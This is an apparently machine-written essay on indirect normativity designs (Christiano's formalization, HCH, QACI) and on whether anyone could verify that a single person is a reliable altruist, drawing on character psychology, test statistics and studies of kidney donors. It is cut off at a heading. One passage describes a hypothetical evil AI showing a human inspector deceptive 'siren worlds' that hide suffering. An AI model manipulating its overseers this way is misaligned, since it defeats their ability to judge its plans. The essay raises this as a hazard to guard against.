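# Choosing and verifying one person whose idealized judgment would be trusted

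## What is being proposed, and what would have to be verified?

Indirect normativity, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a way of giving an artificial intelligence (AI) its goals. The designer describes a process for working out what to aim for, and the AI pursues whatever goals that process would produce. *Indirect normativity*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a typical example of an AI whose values are the ones a rational agent would hold under idealized conditions.

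Some versions replace the rational agent with a single real person. The AI acts on this person's *idealized judgment*, meaning what they would conclude given far more time, information and help in thinking. For example, someone asked over dinner whether a hospital should spend its spare money on hip replacements or vaccines would probably give a better answer after a month with the hospital's figures and a couple of good advisers. The proposals extend this to centuries of thought and any number of advisers. Nobody could observe what the person would conclude under those conditions, so the AI has to estimate it.

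Moral philosophers use the same device without a machine. Idealizing subjectivism is the view that what is valuable, for you, is whatever an idealized version of you would favour. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on this view, raises problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity, and ends up close to the position that people can choose how much authority to give a hypothetical being's attitudes. If so, somebody has to decide to give that authority to one person's idealized self, and should have good reasons for picking that person.

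A selfish person's idealized judgment might well still be selfish, only better thought out. So the designs need a *reliable altruist*, someone who cares about others for their own sake and would still do so when tempted, when given power and after long reflection. Whether anyone could recognise such a person depends partly on what the person's role would be.

### One person with centuries to think

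Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, devised two of the main constructions. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, set out what was to his knowledge the first precise goal to clear a "not terrible" bar: an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously bring about something terrible. He did not think it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes the recipe, which comes to roughly this:

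1. Researchers collect high-resolution data about one real person.
2. They define a virtual person, mathematically, as the simplest system that would match the data.
3. The definition puts the virtual person in an imagined setting, with a large amount of computing power and the ability to create virtual copies of themselves.
4. The virtual person eventually reports a value function, which is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score.
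5. The AI tries to bring about outcomes that score well. It does not know the function, so it works from its best guess and has a reason to improve the guess.

Suppose the AI must advise on the hospital's money. During those imagined centuries, the virtual person has considered how, in general, to weigh pain relieved now against deaths prevented later. Perhaps they had fifty copies of themselves argue about it, then returned to it after a decade. The value function reflects their conclusion in the scores it gives the two kinds of outcome. The AI doesn't have to simulate any of this. It estimates which of the two budgets such a function would score higher and recommends that one.

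The definition depends on the particular person only in its first two steps. The remaining steps are the same whether that person is good or cruel. Using another person's data would give the AI a different goal.

In a comment on *What is paul-boxing?*, a forum thread about what to call the proposal, Christiano separated the proposal into two ideas. The first was to put a human in a box and model them as the simplest thing consistent with the box's inputs and outputs. He thought later work had mostly superseded this idea and that the box had never really been necessary. The second, which he considered probably more important, was to extrapolate someone's values by seeing what they would do in a favourable environment, so it still requires a particular person.

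### A person consulting copies

Christiano's second construction, from 2016, replaces the long deliberation with a crowd. It is called HCH, for "Humans consulting HCH", and the abbreviation contains itself because the definition does too. Take a human, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. In short:

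HCH(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q, when Hugh may put further questions to HCH.

Hugh has, say, an afternoon to answer the hospital question. He does not know enough, so he asks the machine how many years of pain a hip replacement spares the average patient, how many deaths the vaccines would prevent, and how he should compare the two. Each question goes to a copy of Hugh. The copy asked to compare pain and deaths finds the question too hard for an afternoon and splits it again, perhaps into a question about what makes pain bad and another about whether a child's death is worse than an old man's. The questions form a tree, and a Hugh can answer those at the bottom unaided. The copies pass their answers back up, and the Hugh at the top writes his recommendation. The whole tree may have done many lifetimes of work by then, although no single Hugh has thought for longer than an afternoon.

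In 2016 Christiano considered this the best available way to specify a person's enlightened judgment precisely, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. Nobody could build it exactly, but he described approximations that someone could build, such as an algorithm that predicts what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm. He left open whether these would keep reflecting the human's judgment, but hoped they would if the human was suitably prudent and wise. A careful, clear-headed Hugh who cares only about himself meets that condition on most readings, though one can read wisdom as including good motives.

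Every node of the tree is a copy of Hugh. This matters for vetting him because the copies can catch each other's careless mistakes, which need not recur from one copy to the next, but may not catch a bias they all share. For example, if Hugh quietly favours his own country, the copy that checks the answers will favour it too.

The two constructions also test a person's character in different ways. The 2012 deliberator lives through the whole process, so their values have time to drift. In HCH, each copy starts out as the same Hugh, and a copy deep in the tree, working on a question about hip replacements, may not know that anything larger depends on the answer. Copies near the top face the most temptation because they can see what the answer is for.

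### A design built around its user

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) is a later proposal in the same family. The AI first generates a large random text file and sends it to its user, who thinks about it for a day and sends back a file of their own. This exchange actually happens only once, and the AI's goal then depends on what the user would have sent back if the first file had contained something different.

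If the file had contained a request for a utility function (much the same thing as a value function) that represents human values, the user would have given some answer by evening. That answer goes into the file for another imagined day, with a request to improve it, and this repeats until a reply opens with an agreed phrase meaning that the work is finished, followed by a piece of formal mathematics. The AI then maximizes the utility function given by that mathematics. Leake also suggested running a chain of such days for each decision the AI makes, so the hospital question could go into the file directly. Leake and Persson later wrote the scheme out as mathematics at Orthogonal, an alignment research group, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*.

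The user exists before the AI does, so the AI cannot tamper with them to get easier answers, except in some exotic cases. The user's values are locked in, which Leake considers desirable, and it is if the user was a good choice. The definition picks out one person on one day, and the chain has to work with whatever motives that person had then. The simplest version of QACI has one user, though Leake also considers using many intervals from different people who can work together.

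### Why only one?

Specifying one brain is a smaller job than specifying a population. For a population, the designer needs data on everyone, or some way of defining people about whom there is no data, and must also decide whether to include infants and the unborn. Some people worry that minds are too fragile to specify even one, because a slightly wrong simulation would make bad predictions. Christiano, in the thread about naming his proposal, thought this made the job easier, because observations of the real person would quickly rule out a slightly wrong model.

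Even an easier definition can misfire, as Christiano (2011) had already described in *Hazards for formal specifications*. Formal approaches tend to look for the shortest program that reproduces the data. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a human's behaviour is essentially that description, from which we learn nothing about the human alone. He saw a similar difficulty if an agent with far greater resources is simulating the person. So even if selectors choose the right person, the formal definition could still specify something else.

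Relying on a single person also means the designer doesn't need a rule for combining different people's views. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of turning several people's rankings into one social ranking can do all of the following: accept any set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options without regard to the others, and avoid letting one person's preferences always decide. A one-person design meets the first three conditions by giving up the fourth, which makes it a dictatorship in Arrow's sense. A designer could instead compare how strongly different people care, put everyone on some reasonable common scale, and add up the results. That is workable in practice, but somebody must choose the scale, and the choice is itself a judgment about how much each person's wishes count.

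A population also includes people whose wishes hardly anyone wants an AI to serve. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target at all, and point to sociopaths and sadists. Selectors looking for one good person can exclude such people, but could put one of them in charge if they choose badly.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, idealizes everybody. The AI would act on what humanity as a whole would want if it knew more and thought better, to the extent that people's extrapolated wishes agree. A sadist would be one person among billions, so nobody would have to certify any individual as an altruist. But CEV raises problems that the one-person designs avoid: whom to include, how to extrapolate each of them, and how much agreement is enough. Yudkowsky argued for including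 everyone partly to give people less cause to fight over control of the AI, though he later favoured a more limited task for the first very powerful system. An index of work on QACI, *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*, has a heading for posts that treat QACI as an implementation of CEV. It could be one because a public-spirited user might conclude that the AI should do what humanity would want, though everyone would be relying on the user to reach that conclusion.

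Readers of Christiano's work argued about this early on. Besides the two constructions, Christiano had proposed an "approval-directed" AI, which takes whichever action it expects Hugh would rate highest if he considered it at length. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 21*, one reader feared that a superintelligence controlled by one man would invite abuse, and wanted the AI to seek approval from a broad swath of humanity by mobile phone. Another replied that the public's answer would depend on how the AI framed the question, and that most people would not understand complicated questions.

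The choice of person matters only if people would still differ after idealization. Some people who discuss QACI expect nearly everyone to converge on the same values, given enough rationality. If they are right, the selectors could pick any sane person at random. Nobody has shown that this convergence would happen, and it seems unwise to rely on it when the selectors could also try to choose well.

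### Four things to establish

Call the people considered for the role candidates, and the people or body choosing among them selectors. The selectors would have to establish that:

1. The candidate cares about others for their own sake. Someone who volunteers at a hospice because they enjoy the gratitude cares about gratitude.
2. The care is strong enough to outweigh self-interest. Plenty of people care quite sincerely about strangers, up to about the price of lunch.
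3. It is stable across situations. It should not depend on being rested, on being among friends, or on whether the people in need are likeable.
4. It survives power and idealization.

Present good conduct is evidence for the first three, and simple algebra shows how much. Suppose a candidate gives other people's welfare a weight *w* relative to their own, so *w* is 0 for an egoist and 1 for someone who values a stranger's welfare as much as their own. A kind act reduces the candidate's own welfare by *c*, does others *b* of good, and brings the candidate *r* in thanks and reputation. The candidate will do it when *wb* + *r* > *c*, so anyone who sees the act can infer that *w* > (*c* − *r*)/*b*.

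A candidate who secretly gives up $10,000 to do $50,000 worth of good has shown a *w* above 0.2. If the gift also earned them $8,000 worth of goodwill, it shows only a *w* above 0.04. If it earned them $10,000 worth, an egoist would have broken even, so the gift would be no evidence of care. Acts that bring no credit therefore bear on the first point, acts that require a large sacrifice on the second, and a long record in varied circumstances on the third. This evidence is imperfect because *r* is hard to see from outside and includes private satisfactions such as feeling like a good person. Still, the selectors are observing the sort of behaviour they want to know about, in situations where it occurs.

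The fourth point is different because the role changes the candidate's incentives. By staying good, they give up whatever they could have taken, which may be more than anyone has ever had the chance to take, and they no longer need anyone's thanks or have to fear anyone's disapproval. Thirty years of working a till without stealing is mostly evidence of how a clerk handles small temptations. The temptation remains even though the deliberation is hypothetical, because the virtual person can work out what the value function is for and write into it a comfortable place for the original, the original's children, or a favourite religion.

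The weight the candidate gives to others, *w*, would also have to be verified. Past acts set a lower bound on its present value, but the AI would act on its value after idealization, and predicting that from the present value requires a theory of how people change. Present kindness must count for something, since a person who is callous today looks like a worse choice. A theory of how power changes people can at least be checked against historical cases. Nobody has ever gone through idealization, so there are no cases in which a person's conduct beforehand has been compared with their values afterwards.

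### What an altruist might still lack

A candidate could pass on all four points and still be bad at the job. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, an essay that took its idea from Christiano's 2012 proposal, describes an evil AI whose only power is to choose which future worlds it shows to a human inspector. The AI designs a "siren world" that the inspector finds irresistible but that hides appalling suffering at a level of complexity the inspector will never reach. The longer the inspector looks, the better they seem to understand their own values, and every doubt they look into ends up reassuring them.

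The problem does not depend on an evil AI. Some possible worlds are good at seeming good, and an unrestricted search for the future that a judge would like best will favour them. One commenter objected that nobody can search through whole universes. The author replied that the same problem arises whenever people look briefly at an AI's forecast of its own plan and then approve or reject it.

Better intentions would not help the inspector, who means well throughout. The essay's remedies all restrict the search. One is to accept a world that is good enough. Another is to choose only among the results of, say, 25 yes-or-no decisions, which gives 2²⁵, or about 33 million, worlds, few enough that a trap is unlikely to be among them. Selectors would have to test competence separately from motives, and test motives first, because competence makes a candidate with bad motives more harmful.

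Honesty is also a separate trait, since an egoist can be honest and a devoted altruist may lie. The role gives an altruist a motive to lie, because a candidate convinced that they would do more good with it than the others could might hide faults in their past, believing that this helps the world. Even an honest candidate can be wrong about what they would do in a position they have never held. Selectors would still want honesty, because the easiest evidence to get on any of the four points is what the candidate tells them.

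## How well can anyone judge another person's altruism?

A candidate's good deeds help selectors only if they come from a trait that lasts over time and across circumstances. Most people assume that kindness is such a trait, and call a friend kind much as they call her tall. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for about a century over whether this is true, and some have concluded that most people lack such traits.

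### The case against character

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published a large study of children's honesty in 1928. They gave the same children chances to cheat on a test and at a game. Children who cheated at one were more likely to cheat at the other, but the link was modest. Helzer, Furr and colleagues write in *Agreement on the perception of moral character* that this result led psychologists to stop studying moral character and instead study the situations that bring out good or bad behaviour.

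One such study was modelled on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious men walk past an injured traveller and a foreigner stops to help. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) sent forty theology students, some of them in a hurry, from one building to another, past a shabbily dressed person slumped by the side of the road. Of those with time to spare, 63% stopped, according to Stanford SPARQ, a social psychology centre. Those in a hurry were less likely to stop. Some of the students were on their way to give a short talk about the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference. The students' religious personality did not predict who would stop, although it was related to the kind of help given by those who did.

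In Stanley Milgram's obedience study, each participant had to test somebody in another room and give a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know that. At 270 volts the person in the other room was screaming and demanding to be let out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes a version in which 80% of participants went at least that far under pressure from an authority figure, and 65% went to 450 volts, which they believed to be lethal. In another version, two authority figures gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, and the participants stopped at once or one step later.

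Smaller influences seemed to matter too. In one experiment, 88% of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of people who had not found one. In another, participants heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing.

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used these results to argue for a position that became known as situationism. Doris called a trait *global* if it shows up reliably both over repeated occasions of the same kind and across occasions of quite different kinds. Someone with global compassion helps when late, when nobody else is helping, and when an authority says not to. If most people had this trait, experiments like those above should find that most people help whenever help is badly needed, and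 that small things such as finding a dime make little difference. The experiments did not find this, so Harman and Doris concluded that most people lack global compassion, and they expected the same to hold for the other virtues. In 1999 Harman suggested that there may be no such thing as character. Doris, in a 2002 book, accepted *local* traits, such as being brave in court or temperate at home.

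Local traits are a serious problem for anyone who relies on a track record, since nobody has one in the role that the selectors are trying to fill. The rarity of virtue may be less of a problem, because the selectors want only one person. Doris allowed that the experiments are compatible with a few people having real virtues, and many defenders of Aristotle, whose ethics was the argument's main target, reply that Aristotle himself thought virtue was rare.

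### How much of it survives

The dime study had replication problems, though other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. Critics want the Stanford prison experiment, which also featured in the debate, removed from textbooks. Outside the laboratory, Philpot and colleagues watched 219 CCTV recordings of public aggression in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of cases. Victims therefore usually got help, but most bystanders did not intervene. On average, about 16 were present and fewer than 4 of them, or roughly 23%, stepped in.

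A failure to help can also have more than one explanation. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver thought that many of the participants were confused and afraid of embarrassing themselves. Other critics think participants put one virtue above another, as when someone in Milgram's study chose obedience over compassion. The difference matters to selectors because someone who holds back for fear of looking silly, unlike someone who is indifferent, may behave better in private.

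The finding that personality did not predict who stopped for the slumped man is weaker than it looks, because the study had only forty students. With that sample and the usual threshold for significance, a study would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time (0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect positive one). Larger studies find effects of character of about that size, so this one could easily have missed a real effect.

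A situation can also change how everyone behaves without changing who behaves best. Suppose that hurrying halves everybody's chance of stopping to help. Hurrying then has a large effect, but the most helpful student is still the most likely to stop. Helzer and colleagues point out that showing traits exist requires stable differences between people, which powerful situations do not rule out. Psychologists can therefore still study character, and very few of them today would accept the situationists' original claims. This is less helpful to selectors, who need someone good enough, because the most altruistic of a hundred people may still give in if the temptation is large enough to sway all hundred.

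Seymour Epstein, a psychologist, had a statistical reply. A single act is a poor measure of anything, much as a single exam question is a poor measure of whether a student knows chemistry, so researchers should compare averages over many acts. Suppose that any two acts correlate at *k*. Then the average of *n* acts correlates with the average of *n* other acts at

*nk* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*k*).

If the average correlation between single acts, *k*, is 0.4, the average of ten acts correlates with the average of another ten at 0.87. A person's average behaviour over many acts is therefore quite predictable, even when it looks erratic from one act to the next.

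Averaging past acts makes the record more reliable, but it doesn't make the event that selectors want to predict any less variable. If any two past acts correlate at *k*, the correlation between the average of *n* past acts and one further act is √*n* · *k* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*k*). With *k* at 0.4, this is 0.59 for ten acts and never exceeds √*k*, or 0.63, however long the record. These figures assume that the further act resembles the past ones as much as they resemble each other. If conduct in the role correlated at only 0.1 with each past act, even an unlimited record would predict it at about 0.16. A long record is well worth having, but selectors should prefer one that includes some very unusual situations over one that is merely long.

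William Fleeson, another psychologist, treats a trait as a distribution of behaviour. Over a fortnight a kind person will do some very kind things, many indifferent ones, and one or two unkind ones, but their average stays fairly stable from one fortnight to the next. On this view selectors should look at a candidate's worst days as well as the average, and prefer the steadier of two equally kind people. This is especially important for HCH, the tree of copies, because if the data come from an afternoon when Hugh is feeling bitter, every node will start out bitter.

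Walter Mischel, often regarded as the leader of the original situationist movement in psychology, came to think that the way a person's behavior varies across situations has a pattern. He and his colleagues watched children at a summer camp and recorded how each responded to being teased by a peer, approached by a peer, and warned by an adult. Two children might be about equally aggressive overall, but one lashes out when teased and the other when warned by an adult. These "if–then" patterns were stable for each child. What counts as the same situation depends on how the person sees it, so a man who feels criticized at the bowling alley may react just as he does to criticism at the office. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a complaint that all this is common sense in new vocabulary. That may be true, but selectors can still use the idea by looking for the conditions under which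 a candidate's kindness fails, instead of rating it from one to ten.

Christian Miller, a philosopher, argues that most people have *mixed* traits, which operate across many kinds of situations but combine good dispositions with bad ones, and so count as neither virtues nor vices. A person might be reliably moved by suffering but reliably unwilling to help if it means standing out. Such a trait can pass for a virtue for decades if nothing in the person's life triggers the bad disposition. This view seems to fit the experiments better than either the view that people have global virtues and vices or Doris's view that they have only local traits, which are tied to particular kinds of situations. In one respect, it also makes the selectors' task harder than Doris's view does. If people had only local traits, selectors would at least know that they had learned nothing about how a candidate would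 act in the role, whereas with mixed traits they would have learned something real but incomplete, and could easily assume it was complete.

### What a test score is worth

A test's *validity* is the correlation between its scores and what it should measure or predict. In *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) pooled 770 studies that compared personality scores with behaviour in economic games. The simplest is the Dictator Game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. In a Public Goods Game, each member of a group chooses how much to pay into a common pot, which grows and is then split equally. A member who pays in nothing therefore ends up with more money than those who contribute.

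People who play the same one of these games twice tend to act similarly, with a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8. Between different games, the correlation falls to about 0.4, the value used for *k* above. This is roughly what a moderate situationist would expect, since on that view behavior is stable within one kind of situation but much less so across kinds.

Personality scores do worse, with correlations for 51 traits running from −0.18 to 0.26 over all the games together. Honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed, was one of the better predictors. It correlated with generosity at 0.26 in the Dictator Game and at 0.02 among players who could only accept or reject an offer. So the trait shows most where one player can freely exploit another, which is the kind of situation selectors would worry about. Social value orientation had correlations of 0.28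 to 0.40 in games that gave a clear chance to exploit. But psychologists usually measure it by asking people to divide money or points between themselves and someone else, so this is close to predicting one game from another.

The sums in such games are usually small, so how people play may not be a good guide to how they respond to large temptations. Thielmann and colleagues did at least compare games played for real money with games played for imaginary money. For nearly all the traits they tested, the correlations with behavior were virtually identical. The exceptions were Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, which predicted selfish play less well when the money was real. This is a problem for a selector, because these are the traits one would most like to detect when something is at stake.

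Suppose the selectors have a test of altruism with a validity of 0.3, which is a little generous. Both test scores and actual altruism can be put on the scale that IQ tests use, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. A candidate who scores 130 is in about the top 2% of the population. The best guess about their actual altruism is 100 plus 0.3 times the 30 points by which they beat the average, or 109. That guess is nearly as uncertain as one made without the test. If scores and altruism both follow a bell curve, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between about 81 and 137, and roughly a one-in-four chance that the candidate is less altruistic than the average person.

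Comparing two people is no easier. With a validity of 0.3, selectors who pick two people at random and choose the one with the higher score will get the more altruistic one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That validity is quite useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people and wants a slightly better workforce on average, but it is less useful to selectors making one appointment.

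Selectors would also tend to overrate what they had learned. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, found that people predict the outcome that most resembles the evidence, and take too little account of how reliable the evidence is or how common the outcome is. A selector who read a very favorable file would therefore expect an exceptional character, when they should expect one only modestly better than average. The average may well be far below what the role requires.

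Some employers give job applicants integrity tests, which ask about their attitudes to theft and sometimes about things they have stolen. Researchers have long disputed how well the scores predict conduct at work. The dispute matters little to the selectors, because many thoroughly selfish people do not steal from their employers and would pass even an excellent test.

Selectors could instead interview the candidates, asking why they gave the money away or what they would do with unlimited power, and watching their faces. But in experiments, which mostly involve strangers lying about specific facts, people without any aid detect lies only slightly better than chance on average. A candidate who wrongly believes they are altruistic isn't lying, so even a perfect lie detector would pass them.

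### What friends and colleagues know

People who have known a candidate for twenty years have seen far more than any test can sample, such as how the candidate behaved when a sister was ill or when a promotion went to someone else. Helzer and colleagues studied how far such people agree. They asked students and members of the public to rate their own moral character on 41 statements, such as "Tells the truth", and to name relatives, friends and colleagues who could rate them on the same statements. The final sample was 173 people and 493 informants.

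People's ratings of their own overall moral character correlated at 0.36 with an informant's ratings, and two informants' ratings of the same person correlated at 0.24. Helzer and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that character exists, and it would be hard to explain otherwise. They checked whether informants simply gave high marks to people they liked, but controlling for liking made almost no difference.

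Agreement between people and their informants was highest for temperance, at 0.42, and lowest for compassion, at 0.15. Between two informants, it was lowest for honesty, at 0.09. So friends can judge temperance fairly well, but have trouble judging compassion and honesty, the traits that selectors most want to know about. Agreement was lower for statements that raters judged more flattering, and for those that depended more on thoughts than on visible behaviour. Compassion is both flattering and partly hidden. The community members' informants agreed significantly about overall character (0.36), but the students' informants did not (0.08). One possible reason is that the students' informants knew them from more separate parts of life, such as home and college, though the data are not enough to confirm this.

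Other studies are more encouraging. Zola, Condon and Revelle (2021), in *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, found agreement of 0.63 to 0.72 between self-ratings and informants' ratings on four of the five broad personality traits psychologists use most. These traits include extraversion, which is easy to observe and not especially flattering. For moral traits, *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* reports moderately high agreement on honesty-humility and proneness to guilt between people who know each other well. The agreement persisted after allowing for people's tendency to assume that their friends resemble them. Close acquaintance probably helps, so selectors should prefer the judgments of a few people who know the candidate very well to those of many who have met the candidate at conferences.

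The selectors should still ask more than one informant. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if two informants' ratings correlate at 0.24, the average of ten informants should correlate with the average of another ten at about 0.76. For honesty, where the starting figure is 0.09, the correlation should reach about 0.50. But the ten informants may be agreeing on the candidate's reputation, which can be wrong. *What is the moral person like?*, by Pringle, Sun and Carlson, divides moral impressions into the part that a person and their acquaintances share, the part that only the person believes, and the part that only the acquaintances believe. Averaging over acquaintances cancels their individual quirks but not the mistakes they share. If everyone at a charity admires its founder for the same mistaken reason, surveying more of its staff will only make the selectors more confident.

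Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) review the possible measures in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness* and are pessimistic about nearly all of them. They observe that the ideal informant knows the candidate well and does not particularly like them, but such people are hard to find. People tend to nominate informants who think well of them, and informants' reports are on average even more flattering than people's reports about themselves. Informants may also be reluctant to say something damaging when it could have consequences, and few references would have larger consequences than this one.

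A worse defect of self-reports is that their errors may differ from person to person. If every candidate exaggerated by ten points, the best would still come first. Sun and Schwitzgebel suspect that self-reports sometimes rank worse people above better ones. Good people may hold themselves to higher standards, notice more of their own failures, and be readier to admit them, while bad people may not know enough about morality to see what they are doing wrong. They cite a study in which prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the community on every prosocial trait except obeying the law. Informants' ratings could be misleading in the same way, since people choose friends with similar standards, and other Nazis may vouch for a Nazi's character.

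Watching what people do avoids some of this, but behaviour is also ambiguous. In a survey that Sun and Schwitzgebel cite, 47% of online workers said that financial need was their main reason for keeping a bonus payment instead of donating it. A researcher who scored everyone who kept the bonus as selfish would largely have been measuring poverty. A rich candidate who gives away $50,000 and a poor one who keeps $50 may care about strangers equally. Acts that are easy to observe also tend to reveal less. Anyone can check whether a person lies about a coin toss, but few people would judge someone's whole character by it. Adultery and tax evasion would reveal more, but they are harder to observe because people hide them.

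These objections apply chiefly to measuring moral goodness as a whole. Selectors are looking mainly for concern for others, so they don't need to settle how loyalty compares with fairness. Sun and Schwitzgebel grant that the difficulties are less severe for a narrower trait such as compassion, but no instrument they consider comes close to certifying an individual. Combining tests, many informants and a long record would work better than using any one of them, as long as they didn't share the same errors. Most of them do share one, however, because candidates who mislead their friends about their altruism have very often already misled themselves.

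### People who give a kidney to a stranger

If ordinary measures cannot pick out the best candidates, selectors might start with people who have already done something that hardly anyone does, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a study of children who become vegetarian on their own, gives estimates of more than 1,000 such donations in the United Kingdom and about 4,000 in the United States between 2001 and 2022. These donors are the best evidence that unusual altruists exist, because they undergo major surgery for someone they will probably never meet, and it is hard to see what an egoist would gain from that.

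Extreme altruists also seem to differ from other people in ways consistent with what they did. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* compared 347 people who had performed very rare and costly acts of altruism with ordinary controls. The altruists included 27 people who had received a Carnegie Medal for risking their lives to rescue others. As the title indicates, unselfish traits and choices set the altruists apart. The researchers counted only acts so rare that they were unlikely to reflect social expectations. This addresses the common worry that participants in laboratory studies give because they are being watched.

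Much of the work on kidney donors comes from the psychologist Abigail Marsh and her colleagues. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, compared 61 donors with 58 similar people who had not donated. The donors cared more about harm than the non-donors did, but not more about any other moral concern on the questionnaire. They were more inclined to think that people should help strangers as much as those close to them. They were no more willing to harm some people to benefit others, which is reassuring in anyone who might gain a great deal of power. To the researchers' surprise, the two groups did not differ in their basic values.

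Brain scans show differences too. The amygdala is a small structure that helps the brain respond to emotional events, including other people's fear. According to the review *Psychopathy to Altruism*, the right amygdala is larger in kidney donors, even after allowing for the size of the whole brain, and donors respond more strongly than other people to fearful faces. In psychopaths the amygdala is smaller. Several researchers place psychopaths and donors at opposite ends of a single scale, but *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a review from December 2025, found mixed results for the amygdala across studies of altruism in general. The more consistent finding was activity in regions that respond to reward, which fits the idea that giving produces a "warm glow".

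People generally feel good when something they care about goes well, so donors' pleasure in giving does not show that they give in order to feel good. A parent's delight at a child's recovery, for example, is no sign of selfishness. But a selector cannot determine from a brain scan showing pleasure whether the pleasure was the donor's aim or a by-product.

Another experiment helps show whether donors have an ability that others lack. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* describes brain scans of donors and controls as they anticipated and felt pain, and as they watched a stranger do the same. In some regions, donors' responses to their own distress and the stranger's were more similar than those of controls. After the researchers prompted everyone to empathize, this difference disappeared for pain itself but remained in one region for the fear of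 coming pain. Donors may therefore differ from others partly because they empathize without being asked. A selector should want this trait, since nobody will prompt the virtual person to empathize.

All of these are differences between group averages. A donor can have an amygdala of ordinary size, and someone with a large one may never have given anything away. The donors were also scanned after they donated, so the scans alone cannot show that the differences caused the donation.

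The donation itself shows that *w*, the weight the donor gives to a stranger's welfare, is above the net cost to the donor divided by the benefit to the recipient. If the donor regards the operation, the recovery and the small lasting risk as about as bad as losing three months of healthy life, and the recipient gains ten years, then *w* is above 0.025, or one fortieth. These numbers are invented but not absurd. Someone with a *w* of exactly 0.025 would still take thirty years of life from strangers to gain one year for themselves, if nothing but *w* held them back.

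Most donors surely care far more than this, and their rarity is some evidence that they do. But donating a kidney does a lot of good relative to the sacrifice, and part of the reason so few people donate may be that the idea never occurs to them. To show that someone's *w* is high, selectors would need to find people who made large sacrifices to do others only slightly more good than they gave up, but such acts are rare and slightly foolish.

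A kidney donation is also over within weeks. The donor makes a decision, can talk it over with doctors and often family, and cannot take the kidney back if they later feel less generous. The role requires a person to keep declining things they could have at any time. Donating a kidney also doesn't test honesty, or what someone does when nobody can stop them.

Finally, kidney donors give for different reasons. Some cite their faith, and others cite an explicitly utilitarian view that they should do whatever produces the most welfare overall. A selector who looked only at the sacrifice could not tell them apart. With centuries to think, a religious donor might conclude that the best future is one in which everybody worships correctly, while a utilitarian donor might conclude that it is one with as much pleasure as is physically possible.

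## Does choosing the best of many candidates make up for weak tests?

The selectors need only one person and have about eight billion to choose from. A weak test might be good enough if they could give it to a huge number of people and keep only the top scorers. Whether that works depends mostly on the test's errors, especially the rare large ones.

### When almost nobody qualifies

Suppose one person in 1,000 is altruistic enough for the role (the base rate), and a test gives the right answer 90% of the time, both for people who qualify and for people who don't. That is far more accurate than any known test of altruism. If selectors test a million people, 900 of the 1,000 who qualify will pass, but so will 99,900 of the 999,000 who don't. Someone who passes therefore has only a 0.9% chance of qualifying.

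More tests help a lot if they are independent, meaning that among qualified people, and likewise among unqualified people, passing one test doesn't change the chance of passing the next. Each pass then multiplies the odds that a person is qualified by nine. After three tests, 729 qualified people and 999 unqualified ones remain, so the chance that a remaining person is qualified is 42%. After five tests it is 98%.

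Real tests share some of their mistakes, just as a candidate's acquaintances do, so they are not independent. Suppose that one unqualified person in 100 can pass every test. These impostors, some of whom may sincerely believe that they are altruists, number about 10,000 in the million. After three tests they far outnumber the 729 people who qualify, and someone who has passed all three has a 6% chance of qualifying instead of 42%. A fourth test does not raise this chance. From then on, each test removes a tenth of the remaining altruists and hardly anyone else, so after ten tests the chance falls to 3%.

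Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed that a few line-ups are biased, so that each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, and one line-up in 100 is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. This fits a rule in ancient Jewish law that defendants went free if the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court, unanimously condemned them.

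Selectors could use the same rule. In the example above, someone who passes exactly nine of the ten tests is almost certainly an altruist, because the impostors pass all ten and hardly any other unqualified person passes nine. The rule would stop working if the impostors learned of it and deliberately failed one test.

### Ten spies among ten thousand

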